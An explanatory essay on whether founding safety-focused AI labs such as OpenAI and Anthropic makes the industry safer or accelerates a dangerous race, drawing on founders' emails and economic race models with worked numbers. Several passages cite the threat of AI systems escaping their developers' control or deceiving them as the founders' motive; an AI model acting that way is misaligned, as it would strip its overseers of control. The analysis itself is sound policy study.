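# Does founding rival safety-focused AI firms make the industry safer or speed up the race?

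## The question, the firms and the terms

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer whose founders said that reducing the dangers of AI was a main reason for starting it. OpenAI began this way in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Elon Musk made a similar but looser case for xAI in 2023. The founders believed that AI could do enormous harm, through AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons or through systems that escape their makers' control. They responded by building AI themselves, in most cases partly because they distrusted someone who was already building it.

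People who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether founding safety-focused firms helps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the opposite view in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center and its fellow signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build the self-improving AI that the company warns could escape human control.

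### How the firms began

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then one of the strongest AI labs in the world. A month later Altman proposed a lab whose technology a foundation would own, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

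The two men announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. Their public reasoning was milder than their private reasoning, and the announcement does not mention Google. OpenAI (2015) explained that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement the same day. In that copy, OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely"; the text on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely".

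Private discussions focused mainly on DeepMind, Google's lab. Musk told colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Testifying in 2026, he traced part of his motive to a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports Musk's account that Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived. Musk was recalling a rival's remark while he was the plaintiff in a suit against OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits.

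OpenAI's founders soon came to distrust one another too. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically every intellectual task. They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, but added that the company structure under negotiation would let Musk do the same. OpenAI (2024), in a timeline it published while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, reports that he had demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk's own email from September 2017 partly supports this account. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected that to change quickly. He left the board in February 2018.

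Anthropic came out of a second quarrel. Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it at the beginning of 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Anthropic (2021) mentioned none of this in its first public announcement, where it called itself an "AI safety and research company" and reported $124 million in funding to make large AI systems more steerable, interpretable and robust. It also listed GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, among the team's earlier work, so the founders who were worried about AI had also just built some of the most capable AI in existence.

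According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. When he presented the company in July, he said its aim was to understand the universe, and argued that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Sutskever had voted as an OpenAI director to remove Altman in November 2023, and left the company in May 2024. The three founders promised to make a single product, a safe AI far beyond human ability, and to sell nothing before it, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect the work.

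A splinter lab is a new developer founded by people who left an existing one over a disagreement. Anthropic is the clearest example, and Safe Superintelligence probably counts too. xAI fits only loosely, because Musk founded it five years after leaving OpenAI. OpenAI itself was not a breakaway from Google, although its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had worked there.

### Why people who fear AI build it

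The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Staying there is expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever listed for Musk what OpenAI would need "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The first item was to have the best AI results every year, and another was to increase its number of GPUs, a type of specialised chip, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

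Altman's first email to Musk already contains the usual justification for spending the money: if somebody will build the technology regardless, abstaining only changes who does. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He adds that the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. On this view, a careful developer also has some influence on the others. Amodei calls the result he hopes for a race to the top, in which rivals adopt safer practices because a competitor's example gives them an incentive to. He contrasts it with a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety because each fears losing to a competitor that cuts it first.

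Another argument is that a lab with frontier models can study their dangers directly. But Amodei describes the models of 2023 as too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control, and only the current ones as a rich source of insight. If he is right, access to frontier models was less useful for safety research in Anthropic's early years than it is now.

People have doubted the whole plan since OpenAI began. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He argued that by publishing its research,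 a lab in that position "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and apply it at scale.

Karpathy's objection suggests that a safety-focused lab should either be large or stay out. Amodei concedes that being large has a drawback. A leading company has more power to make others improve, he says, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The labs compete for the lead, the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's. A lab can use its lead to be more cautious, but a rival that sees the lead grow has a reason to hurry.

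Frontier spending also brings in customers and investors, which creates a risk of mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its founding purpose towards revenue or growth. The founders tried to guard against this by legal means. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company within it that capped investors' returns. This was a step towards nonprofit conversion, in which a nonprofit, or the business it controls, becomes a company owned partly or wholly by investors. Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings that the 2021 charter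 had instead named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock that carries no economic rights.

### Five parts of a new lab's effect

To judge a lab by its own models alone would miss most of what it does. The right comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the firm had not been founded. The difference between the two worlds has five parts:

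- (a) the danger of the lab's own models, minus the danger of the models that would have taken their place;
- (b) the change in rivals' safety, for instance when they copy a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy;
- (c) the change in rivals' speed, which counts as danger because it leaves less time to study models, test them and pass laws;
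- (d) the change in the lab its founders left, and in trust between labs;
- (e) the lab's influence on law.

Adding these up is a simplification because the parts affect each other. Rivals in a hurry (c) have less time to copy good practice (b). The list is still useful because anyone who uses it to praise or blame a lab has to say which part they mean.

A new firm's commercial success is weak evidence of its total effect. Some of its revenue is business stealing, meaning revenue simply taken from existing firms. A firm's speed can also create a hazard externality, which is danger to others that the firm doesn't take into account. A safety-focused lab in effect promises to take more of that danger into account than its rivals do. Whether it keeps that promise under commercial pressure affects every item on the list.

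An invented example shows how much depends on the first item. Suppose three frontier labs each contribute 10 points of danger, and a new, careful lab contributes 6. The new lab's example makes the three rivals a tenth safer (−3), but its founders' old employer becomes a little more careless because they left (+1). The new lab also helps to pass a useful law (−1).

Suppose that, without the newcomer, an ordinary fourth lab would have hired similar people, bought the same chips and contributed 10 points. The newcomer has replaced a worse competitor, so part (a) is 6 minus 10, or −4. The ordinary lab would have sped up the rivals almost as much, so part (c) is only +1. If there would otherwise have been no fourth lab, all 6 of the newcomer's points are new, and part (c) is its whole effect on rivals' speed, say +4. The last column returns to the replacement case but assumes the newcomer drifts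 until its models are as dangerous as anyone's and its example influences nobody.

| Part | Replaces a worse lab | Adds a competitor | Replaces a worse lab, then drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Own models | −4 | +6 | 0 |
| (b) Rivals' safety | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| (c) Rivals' speed | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| (d) Old employer and trust | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (e) Law | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total change in danger | −6 | +7 | +1 |

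The same careful lab makes the world safer in the first column, where it replaces a worse lab, and more dangerous in the second, where it adds a competitor. With these numbers, its founders should go ahead only if they think the chance of replacing a worse lab is above about 54%, where the expected gain and loss cancel. An added competitor could still do good if its example made rivals more than a third safer, instead of the tenth assumed here.

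Real labs fall somewhere between the first two columns, because their people, money and chips would otherwise have gone to different uses. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to the whole team. If he was right, some of those researchers might otherwise have strengthened Google. In contrast, Anthropic's first funding round was led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded work on AI risk, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. Such backers would probably not have funded a careless lab instead, which makes the early Anthropic look more like an addition. This reasoning does not apply to the far larger sums that ordinary investors put in later.

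The effect of founding a lab can also change over time. A new lab may add a competitor at first, but five years later the market may have grown enough that another company would have taken its place anyway. Founding one lab can also lead to more. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who were previously at OpenAI, so a full account of Altman and Musk's decision to start OpenAI in 2015 would have to include some share of what those three companies have done since.

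No one can observe how the industry would have developed if Anthropic had not been founded in 2021, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from economic models of what a new competitor does to a race, the timing of rivals' decisions before and after a lab acts, and industries such as hospitals and microfinance, where researchers can compare many markets or organisations. Much of the testimony about the AI labs comes from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei runs the company whose record he defends, OpenAI chose which emails to publish against Musk, and some of Anthropic's critics are campaigning to stop the work altogether.

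## How one more competitor changes a race

If a new lab is exactly like the labs already racing, with the same safety, wealth and talent, it can change the race only by adding one more competitor. Economists have studied this case since the 1970s through models of patent races, in which firms spend money to develop an invention and only the first to succeed earns anything from it.

### Races for a harmless invention

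Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which each firm invests once, at the start. A larger investment gives a firm a higher chance of finishing in any given month. When another firm joins, everyone's odds of winning get worse, so each firm invests less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because the newcomer's investment speeds up the race more than the other firms' cuts slow it down.

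Lee and Wilde (1980) replied in a paper with the same main title, *Market Structure And Innovation*, that changed the timing of the costs. In their model, firms pay a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost every month until one of them wins. With this one change, a new rival makes each firm work harder.

Another competitor shortens the race. In Loury's model this only hurts a firm, because it has already spent its money and now has a smaller chance of a return. In Lee and Wilde's model a firm pays monthly until the race ends, so a shorter race reduces the expected cost of extra effort in the same proportion as the expected reward. The firm works harder because, if it fails to finish this month, it is now less likely to get another chance.

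Consider a made-up example in which a firm's speed grows with the square root of its spending and there is no interest. When a third firm joins two others in Loury's race, each firm spends 11% less and the industry moves 41% faster. In Lee and Wilde's race, each firm spends 44% more per month and the industry moves 80% faster.

AI labs have both kinds of cost. A data centre that a lab has already paid for resembles Loury's payment, while salaries, electricity and rented chips resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. So it is unclear whether one more lab makes each of the others try harder, but in both models an extra competitor makes the invention come sooner.

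In both models, each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group. If research has economies of scale at first, too many firms enter as well. A firm that enters or speeds up lowers its rivals' chances of winning, and it has no reason to take their loss into account.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, found a similar bias in ordinary markets where firms must pay to set up. When a newcomer takes sales from existing firms, part of its income comes from this "business stealing", so entering is worth more to the newcomer than to society. Suppose a firm pays 5 to set up and earns 10, of which 8 would otherwise have gone to rivals. The firm makes a profit of 5, but society spends 5 to gain only 2. Product variety can offset this, because customers may gain from having a different product available. A new AI lab might provide that benefit if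 its models were noticeably safer than its rivals', but not if it were identical to them.

A faster race can benefit the public even if it wastes the firms' money, because many inventions are worth far more to the public than to their inventors. Getting a vaccine early, for example, saves lives. But developing AI sooner also leaves less time for safety work.

### Races in which hurrying is dangerous

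*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest an enmity much closer to 1.

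The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount:

- For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains se/μ.
- It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but only if it wins, so this costs it 1/n.

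Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams mean more danger because a team suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win a crowded race, so it has less reason to be careful.

In this model, a newcomer can make a safe race dangerous. When μ is 1 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 33% with three. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four.

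Extra teams also add danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer. For low values of μ, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, so going from two teams to five raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity. Bova and colleagues use the same formula to argue that labs should promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

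Adding teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ). Weak teams then take risks that strong ones don't need to take, and extra teams make it less likely that the winner is weak. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5, where the race was already fairly safe, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ is 1. This case probably doesn't describe AI labs well, because they sell their models and publish test scores, and so know a good deal about one another.

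The number of competitors matters less in other models. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers that copy whichever strategy earns most. If the prize is close, reckless developers take over unless the risk of disaster is high. When ignoring safety makes developers 50% faster, recklessness spreads against the common interest if the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, the risk is high enough that developers behave safely. If the prize is far away, careful developers generally do better. Han and colleagues report that these patterns hold with several developers as well as with two, so on their account a new lab matters less than a belief that the prize is close.

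Competition can even make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analysed a case in which two firms decide when to release an AI product that may turn out to be unsafe. An early release wins customers, but it also shows the rival whether such products are safe. If the advantage of releasing early is large, both firms may release too soon. If testing before release is unreliable and the two products are very similar, each firm may prefer to wait for the other to release first, even though both would earn more by releasing together.

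This is a counterexample to the idea that another competitor always makes firms rush. But it depends on the assumption that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

### Dividing a fixed supply of talent and chips

A new lab may also draw on the same people and chips as the existing ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry in which firms share a fixed pool of resources and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms split the pool, a larger fraction of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

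An earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) shows that adding competitors has two opposing effects. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a firm suffers for its own recklessness only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, which weakens its reason to be careful. On balance, total speed and the chance of catastrophe both rise.

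Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the market has fewer than a critical number of firms. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

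Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10, and that otherwise the winner gains 4. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.2. A firm that stays out while others race can expect −3, because the catastrophe would affect it too. A firm that races with a one-in-four chance of winning can expect −2.3. Each firm is therefore better off racing, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

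Altman's argument to Musk in 2015, that someone would build AI anyway, has the same structure. It can be right for each founder and still leave everyone worse off if they all act on it. The example also assumes that one firm's choice to stay out doesn't change the danger, but the models above suggest that it does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses different mathematics and finds a similar trap. It treats AGI as an investment firms can make now or later, and identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces them to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expected losses. The prospect of a bigger shared catastrophe does not reliably restrain them, but well-designed legal liability can.

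Giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on whether the race is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that more resources may improve safety when there are few firms. To use this result, a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

The idea of a fixed pool fits a splinter lab fairly well on its first day, when its founders have only moved their skills from one company to another. It fits less well once the lab attracts investors who would not otherwise have put money into AI, because their money can pay for new data centres and so enlarge the pool.

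### What a month's delay is worth to a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the opposite case, in which each new lab brings its own computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, decides what share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

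The model measures danger as a hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

Delay lowers the cumulative hazard because safety researchers know more by the time each level of capability arrives, but it also raises the hazard because the world spends longer with dangerous models at each level. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is larger. The value of a month, V, is the net fall in cumulative hazard if every lab delays by one more month.

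The other symbols describe the labs' incentives:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a lab loses by getting everything a month later.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one lab wins.
- B is what each lab is worth without the prize, provided there is no catastrophe.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At 7.5% a month, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that far ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, up from 33%.

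A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Suppose N labs are evenly matched, each with a 1/N chance of winning the prize, and one considers slowing down by a month.

The lab's models account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the total by only V/N. Everything the lab owns depends on avoiding catastrophe, so its expected value rises by the same proportion.

The delay reduces the lab's value in two ways. Everything arrives a month later, which takes away a fraction r of that value. The lab also falls behind, which lowers its chance of winning the prize Π by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this drop by Π and dividing by the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, gives the second loss as a fraction of that value, κ(N − 1)Π / [N(Π + NB)].

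The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition:

**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)**

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month's delay must meet to be worthwhile. If a common rule slowed every lab, the threshold would be r, because the whole industry's hazard would fall and no lab would lose ground to another. Competition raises it in two ways. The first term is Nr instead of r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and the difference, (N − 1)r, is the hazard externality. The second term is business stealing, in which a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize without making the prize bigger.

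An extra lab increases both terms, because each lab now accounts for a smaller share of the total danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. In the main scenario, V also rises as labs put more into research, and labs speed up until V reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

With r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and a prize three times as large as B, the results are:

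| Number of labs | Nr | Business stealing | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under a common rule, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%, whatever the number of labs. Without one, the third lab raises that probability by 22 percentage points and the fourth by only 6, partly because four labs already spend the maximum the model allows on capability research, which is 95% of computing power, with 5% set aside for safety. A fifth lab would raise the hurdle again but could not make the others go faster.

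The number of labs matters in this model because each keeps its discoveries private. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each lab's work would add to a danger that it shared in full. This is almost the reverse of Karpathy's worry that OpenAI was helping Google by publishing. But Gan's result holds only if every lab publishes everything immediately, and Google was free to keep its own work private.

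### How much to trust these numbers

The probabilities in the table depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this split. The row for three labs therefore repeats the assumptions. The model's only results are the changes from that row when the number of labs falls to two or rises to four.

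Nobody has measured κ. If a head start were half as useful, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would be 49%, slightly lower than the table's figure for two. So a mistake about how decisive an early lead is could outweigh the effect of adding a competitor. κ would be lower in a market where customers switch easily to next month's better model than in one where the first lab to arrive keeps them for good.

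The size of the danger also matters. Gan recalculated the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe for three racing labs. A common rule would then lower that probability to 3.8%, so competition accounts for 21 percentage points of danger, down from 69. The hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. With κ refitted to that figure, the formula gives a hurdle of about 1.1% for two labs and a little over 2% for four. Another lab still pushes the others to hurry, but the danger it adds to is much smaller.

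The method fails for probabilities below about 12%, because no positive value of κ then makes three labs choose the assumed research share. Discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than Gan's, but the table isn't much use to someone who thinks that even a full-speed race is fairly safe.

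A less obvious assumption in the table is that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. Each lab's portion of that hazard therefore falls from a third to a quarter when a fourth lab enters. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it also implies that a newcomer makes every other lab's models less dangerous.

Gan therefore tried a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to one third of the original total. A lab's hazard no longer shrinks when others enter, so the first term of the hurdle stays at 3r. The business-stealing term becomes 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π / (Π + NB). With the same inputs as before, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

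In this version, a fourth lab makes the others slow down a little because each lab now has a smaller chance of the prize. But there are now four sources of danger instead of three. If all four labs still spent half their computing power on capability research, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. They spend somewhat less, so the true figure is a little lower. The total danger rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but there is no proof that it always does.

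The two versions give different results for late entrants. In the table, a founder would be right to argue that a fifth lab can hardly make a crowded race worse, because the other four are already going as fast as they can. With a fixed hazard per lab, the fifth slows the others slightly but still adds the danger of its own models.

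## What a more careful competitor changes

Founders of a safety-focused lab expect it to spend more on safety or move more slowly than the labs already racing, so that its models add less danger. Its caution may also change how fast the other labs go.

### A cautious government project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include "cautious public entry" among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. Under this policy, the new competitor is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. As UChicago Harris describes the result, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

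Private firms might respond because losing to a careful rival is less frightening than losing to a reckless one. In the invented race described earlier, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. Losing to a firm whose AGI has a 30% chance of causing one is worth −3, while winning is worth −0.2, so each firm has a strong reason to hurry. If a firm's only serious rival were instead a government project whose AGI had a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, losing would be worth −0.5, only slightly worse than winning. If the project's risk were below 2%, the firm would rather lose.

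The project has this effect only if it might win. If private firms are sure to beat it, each of them faces the same reckless rivals as before. But a project that hurries to keep up may have to become less cautious. It may also take researchers and chips from the pool that private firms share, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool more ways makes the race more dangerous. So a cautious newcomer makes the race safer only if the good it does outweighs the danger of adding another competitor.

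None of this clearly applies to a private lab. Taxpayers fund a government project, so it can go slowly without losing customers or investors. A private lab has to keep its customers and investors, and its rivals know this.

The closest result for private firms comes from UChicago Harris, which reports that if one company can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The hard part is convincing them. Rivals have no reason to slow down if they expect the careful lab to speed up as soon as caution puts it at a disadvantage.

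### One restrained lab among three

Gan modeled how one lab's restraint affects the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three racing labs each devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then held one lab to a lower share, let the other two choose their best response, and compared the outcome with a rule holding all three to that same share.

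| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability under a common rule | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The last column follows from Gan's formula for the odds of winning. The 0.06% in the bottom row is the share that the labs would choose together if they could bind one another. A lab that adopts it alone almost stops developing new capabilities and reaches the end of the takeoff period about four years after its rivals. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction if all the labs adopted it.

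Most of that 18-point drop comes from the restrained lab's own models. If its rivals had ignored it and stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%. The rivals' slowing down accounts for only the other four points.

The rivals react so little because one lab's restraint affects them in opposite ways. When a competitor drops back, each remaining lab is more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But each also has more reason to hurry, because the contest becomes closer to an even match between two labs, where a small head start changes the odds the most.

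Gan works out which reason is stronger when one lab slows down slightly. With N labs, a prize Π and a value B that each lab has without the prize, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so a rival always slows down. With three labs it is 3, the value Gan assumes for Π/B, so rivals don't react to a slight slowdown. With four labs the threshold is 8, so if the prize stayed the same, the other three would speed up a little when one lab became slightly more careful.

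If the careful lab cuts its research share to 10%, its chance of the prize falls from 33% to 19%, but everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 32%. According to Gan's payoff formula, the lab's expected value hardly changes, while each rival's rises by about 40%. Stopping almost completely would lower the lab's expected value by about a fifth. These results depend on the very high starting risk of catastrophe. A founder who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would expect a smaller gain in survival for the same drop in the lab's chance of the prize.

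All of this compares a restrained third lab with a racing one. A founder deciding whether to start a company also has to consider the case with no third lab. In Gan's main version, adding a third lab that almost stops slightly raises the probability of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 57%.

That difference comes almost entirely from Gan's assumption that labs split a fixed total hazard. Even an almost idle third lab shrinks the other two labs' shares of the hazard. They then have less reason to hold back, so they spend 35% of their computing power on capability research instead of 11%. A real lab's models probably wouldn't become safer just because another company exists.

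In Gan's alternative version, where each lab's hazard is fixed, two labs face almost the same incentives whether or not there is an idle third lab, and they spend about 35% on capability research in both cases. The probability of catastrophe is about 56% without the third lab and 57% with it. The extra percentage point comes from the danger of the third lab's own models.

In either version, restraint alone doesn't make the careful lab a useful addition to the industry. The careful lab helps a great deal if it replaces a third lab that would have raced, since the probability is then 57% instead of 75%. If there would have been no third lab, it does slight harm. A safety-focused lab offers more than restraint, but in Gan's model each lab's safety research protects only its own models, so rivals can't copy anything from the careful one.

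### If every lab spent more on safety

Another of Gan's calculations comes closer to estimating what a good example might achieve. If every lab, for whatever reason, raised the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule on capability research, the same 25% share would bring it down to 4.1%.

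The gain from extra safety research is limited because safer labs race faster. Each month of delay then prevents less danger, so a lab has less reason to wait. In this case capability research rises from 50% of computing power to 75%, which is all the computing power not used for safety. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the labs also speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. For example, if safety research were a quarter more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66% once they adjust.

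Gan's model probably overstates how much real labs would speed up. Its payoff formula gives labs nothing for serving customers, so they can take all of their computing power away from customers without lowering their payoff. A company that pays for its chips with this year's sales could not do that.

Gan uses these results to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce the danger but would not slow the race.

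The calculation is still fairly encouraging for a safety-focused lab. In the model, raising every lab's safety share to 25% reduces the danger slightly more than if one lab almost completely stopped, and the careful lab keeps its chance of winning. But this assumes that all the rivals follow, and 25% is five times the share they start with.

### Stopping only if the others stop

In Gan's model each lab chooses its pace once and keeps to it, whereas real labs watch one another and adjust. When an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that would all like to slow down don't.

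In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing more powerful technology, unlike using what already exists, risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk therefore depends only on the firm in front, and it disappears when both have stopped.

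Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster. The firm carries on whatever its rival does. Later, when the technology is more advanced, another month might bring 2% more profit and a 4% risk. The firm would now like to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If the rival carries on, stopping doesn't remove the danger, and the firm loses profits as it falls behind.

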